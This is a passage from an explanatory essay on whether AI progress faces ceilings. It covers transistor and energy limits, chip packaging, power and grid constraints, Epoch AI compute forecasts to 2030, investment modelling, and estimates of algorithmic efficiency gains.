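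A bigger problem is that the model uses the process name as a stand-in for transistor size. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found that these names had tracked a transistor's smallest dimension fairly well in the past. On imec's roadmap, however, the name reaches 0.7 nanometres in 2033, when the gates are still 42 nanometres apart, and three more generations follow by 2041.

They also left out stacked chips, did not model heat explicitly, and assumed that transistors would keep shrinking at their old pace. Shrinking has since slowed, which delays any limit but also means slower progress in the years before it. Their more cautious conclusion, that conventional GPUs will become much harder to improve around the mid-2030s, still looks reasonable.

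### Density, energy and price

Density matters to AI developers only because it helps them get more computation per joule or per dollar. Longterm Wiki's *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware* summarises an Epoch AI study of 47 AI chips released between 2010 and 2023, which found that operations per second doubled every 2.3 years, operations per second per dollar every 2.1 years, and operations per joule every 3 years. All three grew faster than the density of Nvidia's chips.

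Large energy savings can also leave the price of computing little changed. Ho and his co-authors took a price of $30,000 for an H100 and calculated that running it at full capacity for five years would use about $3,000 of electricity. Eliminating that electricity use would save the owner less than a tenth of the total cost. If the chip became nearly free, electricity would become the main expense, and the energy needed for each calculation would limit how cheap computing could get.

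There are at least four ways to get more computation without denser transistors:

**Bigger packages.** A lithography machine can expose only about 8.6 square centimetres at a time, an area called a reticle. This normally limits the size of a single chip, but a package can combine several chips. TSMC already makes packages of 5.5 reticles. It plans 14-reticle packages for 2028, with room for about ten large processors and 20 stacks of memory, and 40-reticle packages for 2029. But a package with ten processors needs about ten times the power and silicon of a package with one, so it does little to lower the price of computation. Sending data off a chip also takes energy, which Ho and his co-authors put at 1 to 10 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit. Fetching a 16-bit number from a neighbouring chip therefore takes at least 16 picojoules, over 20 times what an H100 uses to calculate with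 it.

Stacking chips on top of each other shortens the wires between them. This works very well for memory, where most cells are idle at any moment, but processors are harder to stack because of their heat. An H100 already produces around 86 watts per square centimetre, roughly ten times as much as a kitchen hotplate, and a second layer would double the heat passing through the same surface. Better cooling raises the limit on how much heat can pass through that surface but doesn't remove it.

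Most of the transistors in a general-purpose chip handle control and data movement rather than arithmetic. Ho et al. calculated that an H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle, while a 16-bit multiplier alone needs about 4,800. Even if only a third of the chip works on such operations, that third has about ten times as much circuitry as the arithmetic requires. Designers can build a specialised chip by removing some of the other circuitry, but they can make this gain only once, and the resulting chip is useless for other jobs. A chip built around one type of neural network is a poor investment if researchers move on to another.

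Chips can do more operations with the same amount of circuitry if they use less precise numbers. Long multiplication of two 16-digit numbers takes 256 small products, while two 4-digit numbers take 16. Binary multipliers work in much the same way, so going from 16 bits to 4 could reduce the arithmetic circuitry 16-fold. In practice, the B200 does only about four times as many operations at 4 bits as at 16, partly because the rest of the chip doesn't shrink as quickly. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and rounding errors can make a model worse. The industry has already made most of this gain, because a number can't have fewer than one bit.

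Hardwareluxx's *TSMC Europe OIP 2026* (2026) reports that TSMC still expects larger packages and stacking together to increase computing capacity 87-fold within five years, while memory bandwidth grows 34-fold. The company expects the energy efficiency of its logic to improve only 2.3-fold over a similar period, between its N3P and A12 processes. If nothing else improved, a package with 87 times the capacity would use about 38 times the power. Each calculation would also have less than half as much memory bandwidth. The projection covers the capacity of a single package and does not imply that computation will become cheaper.

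### The least energy a calculation can use

In 1961, Rolf Landauer of IBM showed that erasing a bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, whatever the machine. The amount depends only on the temperature, *T*, and Boltzmann's constant, *k*:

$$E = kT\ln 2 = (1.38 \times 10^{-23}) \times 300 \times 0.693 \approx 2.9 \times 10^{-21}\ \text{joules}$$

at 300 kelvin, a warm room. The B200 does about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second on 1,000 watts, or 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each. That is about 150 million times the Landauer limit.

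This comparison overstates the room for improvement, because one operation involves many bits. Ho et al. estimate that a very lean 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which about 30 switch in a typical operation. A 16-bit multiplier would switch about 480. If each switch erases one bit, the minimum energy per operation is 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, and the B200 uses about 300,000 times that.

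Even this is out of reach for ordinary chips. At the Landauer limit, random thermal motion would flip bits constantly. To be reliable, a switch needs perhaps 10 to 350 times as much energy. The chip also has to charge its wires. Ho and his co-authors add these two costs:

$$E = Q\,N + C\,L\,N\,V^2$$

*Q* is the energy per switch and *N* the number of switches per operation. *C* is the capacitance of a wire per metre, *L* the average length of wire charged with each switch, and *V* the voltage. The estimate uses random values drawn from a range for each quantity, such as 30 to 3,000 switches and 0.1 to 0.6 volts. With every quantity at the middle of its range, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules.

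Their central estimate for the ceiling is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. They divide by 16 to convert this to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ sixteen-bit operations per joule, and conclude that there is a 50% chance that efficiency stops improving before it exceeds 207 times that of the H100. The B200 is already more efficient than the H100, which leaves a factor of about 130. In 4-bit operations, the B200 is about 500-fold below the ceiling, because switching to 4-bit numbers raises its efficiency by much less than the 16-fold that the conversion assumes.

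If energy efficiency doubles every three years, a 130-fold improvement over a 2024 chip will take until about 2045. One standard deviation in the 130-fold estimate is a factor of five in either direction, which moves the date to about 2038 or 2052. TSMC's plans imply a doubling only about every four years, at least for improvements from manufacturing, which would delay the date further. In a LessWrong reply about *Predicting GPU performance*, the forecasters wrote that most estimates based on the Landauer limit gave predictions very similar to those based on size limits. The later 130-fold estimate suggests that energy efficiency could keep improving for a decade or more after the median date at which transistors stop shrinking in their forecast.

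The estimate depends heavily on voltage, which ended Dennard scaling when it stopped falling as transistors shrank. Today's chips run at about 0.7 volts, and the middle of the assumed range is about 0.25. Lowering the voltage that far would cut the energy for charging wires eightfold. But an industry roadmap that Ho and his co-authors cite projects a drop only to 0.6 volts, and other researchers think chips need at least 0.5 in practice. If those researchers are right, the ceiling is considerably lower than 130-fold.

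The ceiling also applies only to conventional digital chips. The estimate excludes analog and optical computing, circuits that calculate inside the memory, and reversible computing, which avoids Landauer's bound. The bound sets a minimum energy for erasing information. An ordinary AND gate has two inputs, and an output of 0 could have come from any of three input combinations. The gate has therefore lost information, which releases heat. A reversible gate keeps enough of its input to run backwards, so it loses no information and has no minimum energy per operation.

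A reversible computer needs extra circuitry to hold intermediate results, and extra steps to undo them without erasing anything. It also has to switch slowly, since charging a wire gradually wastes less energy than charging it all at once. It would therefore need more hardware than a conventional computer to do the same work in the same time. That makes little sense while chips cost ten times as much as their electricity, but it could become attractive if chips got much cheaper.

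### Whether every technology has a ceiling

Keller's generalisation holds up well for certain quantities. A large electric motor turns more than 95% of its electricity into motion, so a perfect one would deliver about 5% more. The best gas-fired power stations convert about 64% of their fuel's heat into electricity, and the thermodynamic limit at their operating temperatures is about 84%. Signals in ordinary optical fibre travel at two thirds of the speed of light, so their speed can increase by at most 50%.

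The philosopher Magnus Vinding argues that many technologies are already close to their physical limits. If so, those fields can't repeat the large improvements of the past two centuries, and growth should slow as more technologies approach their limits. This argument is stronger than Keller's because it includes a claim about how far technologies are from their limits.

Technologies vary greatly in how far they are from their physical limits. Conventional chips may have a factor of a hundred or so left in energy efficiency, and a different kind of computer might have far more. Burning a kilogram of petrol releases about 46 million joules. Splitting a kilogram of uranium-235 releases almost two million times as much, and even that is only 0.1% of the energy contained in its mass. Someone who correctly calculated the limits of combustion in 1900 would still have learned little about how much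 energy people could obtain from other sources.

Efficiency limits also restrict only the output from each unit of input. Motors have been close to their maximum efficiency for decades, but manufacturers can still build more of them and put them to new uses. Similarly, if chips stopped improving, companies could still build more of them.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make a related argument in their 2023 review of whether AI could cause explosive growth, which they define as economic growth of more than 30% a year. They accept that physics sets limits, but consider them too distant to prevent such growth this century. Rough arithmetic partly supports this view. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and the sunlight reaching the Earth carries more than 8,000 times as much. If energy use grew by 30% a year along with the economy, it would equal that sunlight after about 35 years.

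Waste heat would become a problem sooner. At 60 times today's energy use, heat from non-solar sources would warm the planet about as strongly as the greenhouse gases people have added so far. Energy use growing at 30% a year would reach that level in 16 years. The economy would then have to use energy much more efficiently, rely on sunlight that would have heated the Earth anyway, or move some of its industry into space.

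Growth at that pace therefore couldn't last a century on Earth, so Keller would be right that it has to end. But the economy would have grown 60-fold before the heat became a serious problem. Vinding's evidence makes it harder to believe that better motors and power stations could drive such growth, but Erdil and Besiroglu expect it to come mainly from AI doing people's work. How much of that work AI can do depends on how many chips the world can build and power.

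## How fast total computing power can be built

How fast suppliers can produce chips, electricity and buildings determines how much compute AI developers have in any given year. A limit on the density or efficiency of a single chip does not cap total compute, because companies can keep adding chips, at least until energy or waste heat becomes the limit.

### Chips, speed and running time

The compute that goes into training a model is

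$$C = N \times P \times u \times t$$

where *N* is the number of chips, *P* is the most operations each can do in a second, *u* is the share of that maximum they achieve in practice, and *t* is the running time in seconds. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, from August 2024, gives figures for Llama 3.1 405B. Meta ran 16,000 H100 chips for 72 days, or 6.2 million seconds. Each can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at full speed they would have done 10²⁶. The training took 4 × 10²⁵, which means the chips achieved about 40% of their maximum.

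Growth rates multiply in the same way. A developer that uses 1.6 times as many chips, each 1.6 times as fast, for 1.2 times as long gets about 3.1 times the compute. If chips stop getting faster, the developer still gets 1.9 times as much. Epoch AI doubts that developers will let a run last more than a year while better algorithms keep appearing, which would limit growth in run length to a factor of five from 72 days.

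A developer can also take a larger share of the chips that exist. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. By taking the rest, they could multiply their compute by three to five, on top of any growth in the world total.

### How fast compute has grown

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, an estimated 10% to 20% of all AI supercomputing capacity. The performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, with the number of chips and the performance per chip each growing 1.6-fold. Power needs doubled every year because energy efficiency improved only 1.34-fold a year.

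The leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts. If the trends continued, the leading system in June 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors.

Epoch AI has since measured the record for computing capacity in a single data centre, the record for power capacity, and the capacity that chipmakers add worldwide each quarter:

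| Measure | Period | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance of leading supercomputers | 2019 to early 2025 | 2.5-fold |
| Power needs of leading supercomputers | 2019 to early 2025 | 2.0-fold |
| Computing capacity of the largest data centre | August 2024 to mid-2026 | 3.3-fold |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre | mid-2024 to September 2026 | 2.3-fold |
| New capacity worldwide per quarter | since 2024 | 2.5-fold |

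The 3.3-fold rate doesn't show that growth has sped up. It is based on ten observations, and when Epoch AI varied them within their likely errors, the rate ranged from 2.3 to 5.1. Epoch AI also expected the record to rise little before the second half of 2027. Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents (the number of H100 chips that would match its computing power), and two sites with about 3.5 million each should follow by January 2028 if their owners finish them on time.

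The power needs of the largest site have grown faster than the older trend of doubling every year. Under that trend, starting from Colossus's 300 megawatts, the largest site would have needed about 700 megawatts by mid-2026. But Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle site, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, already has about 1,100 megawatts.

The worldwide figures are the better test of Keller's claim that growth is becoming linear. The amount of compute that chipmakers add each quarter more than doubles every year, whereas under linear growth it would stay the same. Growth has slowed from 2023, when quarterly additions were rising about sixfold a year. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown since then, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

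### Electricity and grid connections

In January 2026, the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). If compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and efficiency 1.34-fold, power needs will grow almost 1.9-fold a year and reach about 230 gigawatts by January 2031. If the United States keeps half of the world's AI capacity, as Epoch AI assumes elsewhere, it would need about 115 gigawatts, roughly a quarter of the 477 gigawatts that American power stations produced on average in 2023.

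The most recent American power stations above 3 gigawatts took about five years to build, but Epoch AI thought a developer could add a lot of gas or solar power within three to five years of deciding to. Pilz and colleagues expect power to be the main constraint on continued growth.

The best reason to doubt that power will limit construction is that electricity costs much less than the chips it runs, so a developer can pay twice the usual rate with little effect on total cost. Epoch AI put the cost of the infrastructure to power the chips at around 40% of the cost of the chips by 2030. That is expensive, but in most cases it would not make a profitable data centre unprofitable. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that growth in energy, chips, data and investment can continue through 2030. It lists shortages of chips or energy, changes in investor sentiment and tight regulation among the most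 credible causes of a slowdown.

A data centre also needs a connection to the grid, which can take longer than putting up the building. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that power plants that opened in 2023 had typically applied for a grid connection almost five years earlier. xAI ran Colossus on mobile generators because the local grid didn't have enough capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*. In October 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he might have chips in stock that he couldn't plug in. Tunguz's *What if we run out of capacity?* quotes him blaming a lack of "warm shells", buildings with power ready for the chips.

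Developers can also generate power on site, so the grid delays some projects and raises the cost of others, but it probably doesn't determine how fast the industry as a whole builds.

### Memory, packaging and construction

AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which competes with ordinary computer memory for manufacturing capacity. In *Is the AI compute crunch here?*, Alderson reports that the price of a common type of ordinary memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025, a sign of scarcity. He expects relief when new factories start production in 2028, and Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, also said there would be "no relief until 2028". A chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, so companies that began building in 2026 could hardly produce much sooner.

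Memory matters as much for running models as for building processors. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) considers Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia processors. To generate each token, the rack has to read 500 gigabytes of parameters from memory, which takes about 0.9 milliseconds, but the same reading can serve many users. Memory sets the speed until the rack is serving about 870 users at once, when calculation becomes the limit. Below that number, extra calculating power would sit idle.

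The same analysis gives some evidence that memory won't be the lasting limit. Memory bandwidth on the world's AI chips was growing 4.1-fold a year and processing power 3.4-fold, so processing power should eventually limit the running of models more than memory bandwidth does. But a memory shortage could still keep chipmakers from selling more processors.

Epoch AI wrote in August 2024 that memory and packaging were holding back chip production. Packaging is the step in which manufacturers join processors and memory into one unit. TSMC said it was roughly doubling its packaging capacity each year. In January 2026 it announced that it would spend up to $56 billion that year on expansion, and customers still wanted more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Even so, output can rise quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which helps Google make its AI chips,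 shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter and with twice the total computing power. Other customers may have received fewer chips as a result.

Buildings are the quickest part of expanding computing power. The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's analysis of satellite images and permits. Alderson lists construction labour among the causes of delay, but a developer usually waits longer for a new power station than for a data centre.

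BCG Henderson Institute's *Computing Power Lessons* (2024) called a structural scarcity of computing power "far from obvious" even if demand for AI grew strongly. By May 2026 a shortage looked more likely, as Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to produce them only 3.4-fold. However, its estimates of current capacity and demand overlapped. It estimated that the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce 500 million to 20 billion tokens a second, depending on the length of the requests, and that demand was between 200 million and 4 billion.

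Capacity for AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI. If demand overtook supply, developers would raise prices, limit usage and move some customers to smaller models, but total compute would keep growing as fast as suppliers could build it.

### Whether training can keep scaling to 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be possible by then. That run would be about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, which was about 10,000 times the size of GPT-2's.

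The run would be 5,000 times as large as Llama 3.1 405B's but would need only about 200 times its 27 megawatts, or roughly 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit numbers to double efficiency again, and training to last three times as long, which together divide the power needed by 24.

A single site may not be able to supply that much power, but a developer can spread a training run over several. Epoch AI expected American AI data centres to have about 30 gigawatts of capacity by 2030. It guessed that the largest company would have a third of this and use 80% of its share for one run, or about 8 gigawatts. It also thought the links between sites could carry enough data.

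It then estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow:

| Constraint | Supply in 2030 | Largest training run (operations) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power for a network of sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays within the run | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

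The delays arise because training works in steps. In each step, the chips pass a batch of text forward through the model's layers, pass corrections back, and update the parameters. Each layer has to wait for the previous one, and data takes time to travel between chips, so a step has a minimum duration no matter how many chips are used. If a run needs ten million steps and each takes at least a second, the run takes at least about 116 days.

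Developers can reduce the number of training steps by processing more text in each, but beyond a certain amount, the extra text improves the model less and less. Larger models also need more steps. These constraints limit how much compute a developer can use productively in a given time, although faster connections between chips would raise the limit. Epoch AI estimated that the limit is at least 15 times the size of the training run it forecast for 2030.

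As of 2026, power has grown faster than these forecasts expected. The forecast assumed that AI's power capacity in the United States would grow by 47% a year, while the growth in compute and efficiency since 2024 implies that capacity worldwide has grown by almost 90% a year. Epoch AI also expected campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and New Carlisle reached the lower end of that range about four years early.

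Chips are roughly on schedule. The central estimate was that one developer could train on 100 million H100-equivalents in 2030. If that is a quarter of the world's supply, the world needs 400 million. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and at 2.5-fold growth a year the total would pass 400 million in 2029. (Its January count was only 15 million, so these numbers are rough.)

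The size of the training runs is harder to check, because developers rarely publish their training compute any more. The largest known run in Epoch AI's list is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Fourfold annual growth from GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ in March 2023 would have given the same figure for July 2025, when Grok 4 came out. The trend gives 2 × 10²⁷ for July 2026, but outsiders can't tell whether any run has reached that size.

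Training a model with 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a single data centre would take about 10 million H100-equivalents, assuming 8-bit precision, 40% of maximum speed and 300 days of training. The largest site planned for January 2028 has 3.7 million. If the capacity of the largest site then grows 2.5-fold a year, it will reach 10 million in early 2029, and the run could finish by the end of that year. The forecast still looks feasible, provided that someone wants to pay for the run and can use the whole site for training.

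### Investment and compute in the GATE model

Whether anyone will pay for more compute depends on what it earns. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an economic model of this link. In the model, AI progress depends on effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. More effective compute lets AI automate more tasks, automation raises economic output, and part of that output pays for more compute. A hypothetical planner decides how much to invest, with the goal of letting people consume as much as possible over time.

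Buying compute quickly costs more than buying it slowly, because suppliers have to expand. Let *x* be the compute that the planner adds in a year, as a share of what already exists. The adjustment costs in GATE multiply the ordinary price of each chip by

$$\frac{(1 + ax)^{\chi} - 1}{\chi a x}$$

where *a* and *χ* set how steeply costs rise. Epoch AI considers values of *χ* above 2. With *a* = 1 and *χ* = 3, chosen only as an example, adding 50% costs 1.6 times the ordinary price per chip, adding 100% costs 2.3 times, and adding 300% costs seven times.

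Compute also wears out or becomes obsolete at about 30% a year, so the planner has to replace that much every year to keep the total constant. This rate probably overstates the loss, since an obsolete chip still does as many calculations as before. Hardware improvements benefit only new chips, while a better algorithm immediately raises the effective compute of every chip in use.

Heat ultimately limits usable compute to 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year, which is what the most efficient conventional chips could do with 1% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. That is about 300 million times what 20 million H100s can do. Starting from those 20 million H100s and growing 2.5-fold a year, compute would reach the limit in about 21 years, but only if chips reached their maximum efficiency.

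Suppose businesses adopt AI more slowly than the planner expected, so compute adds less to output, and the planner halves spending on chips. If the planner had been adding 100% a year, that rate falls only to 65% with the example values, because slower buying also lowers the price per chip. Replacement still takes up 30%, so the compute in use grows by 35% a year instead of 70%. Training runs then grow more slowly, AI automates fewer tasks, and output provides less money for the next round of investment. If the planner also cuts research, chips and algorithms improve more slowly too.

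This is the most precise version of Keller's argument, since slow acceptance reduces returns and low returns reduce capability. It also gives the opposite result when adoption goes well. The design of Epoch AI's model determines the direction of these effects, but their size and timing depend on assumptions that users can change. The most important is how much effective compute it takes to automate every task, which nobody knows. The model also assumes that some amount is enough, and it leaves out shortages of training data. It produces an economic explosion long before heat matters if a user sets the required amount low enough, but not if the amount is very high.

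### When software gets ahead of hardware

Software could also improve faster than anyone can build the hardware to run it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models AI systems that help to develop their successors. It defines "physical headroom" as the compute that exists when the software first reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), divided by the compute needed to run it at that level. If headroom is below 1, developers have the software but too little compute to deploy it.

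Burtsev assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as AGI and that physical compute grows by about 28% a year. In his main example, software takes 11.8 years to advance from AGI to superintelligence. If the compute available when AGI software is ready is 8 times what AGI needs (a headroom of 8), hardware never causes a delay. With a headroom of 2, compute still has to grow 50-fold, which takes almost 16 years, so hardware delays superintelligence by about four years. With a headroom of 0.75, hardware delays even AGI by a little over a year.

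All these values are illustrative, and compute has recently grown much faster than 28% a year. At the recent pace of 2.5-fold a year, a 50-fold increase takes little more than four years, and hardware wouldn't delay the main example. Hardware matters more in Burtsev's fastest scenario, in which software gets from AGI to superintelligence in less than six months. With a headroom of 8, compute would still have to grow 12.5-fold, which takes almost three years even at the recent pace.

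Construction could therefore delay the kind of runaway growth that Keller rejects, but only by a few years. That delay depends on the hundredfold requirement. If better algorithms reduced the requirement to tenfold, developers would need only 25% more compute than they already had, and at the recent pace they could install it in about three months.

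## Whether AI software has a ceiling of its own

If chips stopped improving, programmers could still look for ways to get more out of existing ones. Software has a ceiling of its own only if no program can get below some minimum amount of computation, data or error. Keller doesn't name such a minimum, but mathematicians have proved that minimums exist for some tasks.

### The least computation a task can take

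Sorting is the standard example. A program that puts a million names in order by comparing them two at a time has to tell apart 1,000,000! possible orders, and each comparison has only two outcomes. In the worst case it therefore needs at least

$$\log_2(1{,}000{,}000!) \approx 18.5 \text{ million comparisons}$$

Merge sort, which John von Neumann described in 1945, can sort a million names with at most about 19 million comparisons. It has been proved that no program that sorts by comparing names in pairs can lower that maximum by more than 2% or 3%, so this is a ceiling much like those in physics. The limit doesn't apply to programs that sort in other ways, such as putting names into piles by their last letter, then by the one before it, and so on.

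Most of a neural network's compute goes to multiplying matrices, or grids of numbers. Multiplying two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices by the school method takes a trillion multiplications. The only obvious minimum is the 200 million steps needed to read the numbers in both matrices, which is 5,000 times lower. Volker Strassen found a method that needs fewer multiplications in 1969, and mathematicians have found better ones since, though most are too cumbersome to use. Nobody knows how close to the minimum a method can get.

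Nobody has defined tasks like writing a good research paper precisely enough to prove a minimum amount of computation for them. Such a proof would have limited practical importance anyway, because a program rarely has to be perfect. The computation needed for perfect play in chess provably grows exponentially as the board gets larger, but a phone can beat the world champion on an ordinary board.

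Some parts of AI software are near a ceiling. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. A kernel that runs at 50% of the chip's top speed can become at most twice as fast. Llama 3.1 405B trained at about 40% of its chips' top speed, so better use of the same chips could have sped up training by a factor of 2.5 at most.

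### Limits in data and prediction

The amount of data sets another proven limit. With 100 tosses of a bent coin, one can confidently estimate its chance of landing heads only to within about ten percentage points. Getting to within one point takes about 10,000 tosses, whatever the algorithm. In general, processing data can't add to the information it contains about the world.

This limit applies when software needs facts that nobody knows yet, but not when it only has to work out the consequences of known facts. DeepMind's AlphaZero started from the rules of Go and, by playing against itself, learned to beat the best earlier programs. Mathematics and much of programming are similar because a computer can check the answers. Medicine is different because somebody has to give a new drug to patients to find out whether it works.

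No one knows whether a shortage of data will hold back AI as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. They think filtering web text can produce a large gain only once, but developers may be able to keep producing new exercises for later training, possibly with the help of AI.

The third possible ceiling is the irreducible error in scaling laws, which remains however much compute and data a developer uses. Claude Shannon's information theory guarantees that some error will remain for any source of text that isn't fully predictable, but the amount has to be estimated. Hoffmann's formula puts it at about 1.7, while *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses 1.9 for a different collection of text. Both numbers come from extending curves beyond the models anyone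 has trained.

A lower limit on prediction error doesn't imply an upper limit on ability. Suppose a text lists thousand-digit numbers, each followed by its prime factors. The factors contain no irreducible error, because each number fully determines them, but no existing computer could work them out. A model that predicted the factors perfectly would be far beyond any human mathematician and could break much of the encryption on the internet.

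### What the brain shows about the room left

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses around 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first twenty years. Training Llama 3.1 405B took up to 47 million kilowatt-hours, about 13,000 times as much. Llama also trained on trillions of words, while a twenty-year-old has probably heard and read a few hundred million.

The energy comparison mixes up hardware and software, since a brain is a very different machine from a chip. Comparing calculations would be better, but nobody knows how many a brain performs. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy estimated that matching a brain would take roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, with 10¹⁵ as a central figure. Twenty years of computing at the central rate comes to about a sixtieth of Llama's training compute, though at the top of the range it exceeds what Llama used.

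People also start with a brain that evolution has shaped, and never learn as many facts as Llama did. So the brain is good evidence that a system can learn from far less text and with far less energy than today's models need, but weaker evidence that it can learn with far less calculation. The brain doesn't mark a ceiling, because there is no reason to think evolution found the best possible way to learn.

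In 2025, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of the research group Forethought assumed that once AI could do all AI research, software could still become between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ times as efficient before nearing its effective limits. The range spans a factor of ten billion, which reflects how little is known about those limits.

### How fast algorithms are improving

Researchers know more about how fast AI software improves than about its limit, though their knowledge of the speed is also incomplete. They usually measure the speed by how much less training compute developers need each year to reach the same capability.

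In 2024, Anson Ho and others estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a statistical model to the published results of hundreds of language models and counted only pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got about sixfold. They combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score, *C*, and related it to training compute, *F*:

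$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here *k* is the benefit of more compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. Comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama isolates *k*, since models of one generation share algorithms and data. The average *k* was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about six. This result depends heavily on which generation one uses. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50.

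The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates much higher rates. For each level of capability, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and 60-fold on an average weighted by the author's judgement of each line.

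| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Total after five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and others, 2024 | 3-fold | 240-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 7,800-fold |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 1 million-fold |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 780 million-fold |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's covers 2023 to 2025 and includes training after the initial stage, which improved a lot in those years. It also measures catching up, which is easier than leading because a small model can learn from a large one's outputs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model.

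The methods also have weaknesses. A trend line fitted to only a few models can be absurdly steep. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched it with about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, a year's improvement would be 5¹²-fold, or about 244 million-fold. The threefold estimate comes from a statistical model based on the assumption that all developers have equally good software at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could make the estimate as much as nine times too high.

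According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, *The Price of Progress* also found a threefold yearly improvement, based on the falling prices of open models after allowing for cheaper hardware. The match is only weak confirmation, because prices reflect the cost of running a model, which needn't fall at the same rate as the cost of training one. Anson Ho now guesses that the training requirement falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

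### Gains that depend on scale

A tenfold yearly gain is hard to reconcile with what programmers have changed. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's software would be about a million times as efficient as that of OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Yet Epoch AI points out that the two designs aren't that different. Better data probably explains part of the gain. Another explanation, from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, is that a few inventions save more compute the larger the model is.

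Researchers took a small transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models since its invention in 2017, and removed its later improvements one at a time. Most of these improvements had each saved less than half the compute. The researchers then compared the full modern design with an LSTM, the older type of network that the transformer replaced. The separate savings multiplied to a 21.7-fold gain, but the actual gain was 7.9-fold because the improvements overlapped. Even with generous allowances for better data and other untested changes, the total gain at small scale stayed below 100-fold. A 2024 study had estimated 22,000-fold for roughly the same period.

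The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with model size. To reach a fairly high prediction error, the LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute, and to reach a lower error it needed 29 times. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² operations, roughly what a typical notable model of 2023 used, and got a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352, and the change from Kaplan's to Hoffmann's advice on how to divide compute between data and parameters contributed a factor of 3.7. All the other improvements they counted contributed a combined factor of only 2.6.

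If this is right, much of what looked like steady invention was developers getting more out of two old ideas by spending more on compute. Even if nobody invented anything, leading models would keep improving by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer of the same size.

The extrapolation is very long, though. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, about a hundred-thousandth of the compute to which the trends were extended. Better settings for the LSTM might also have narrowed the gap. Epoch AI notes that capabilities kept rising in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, so scale cannot explain everything.

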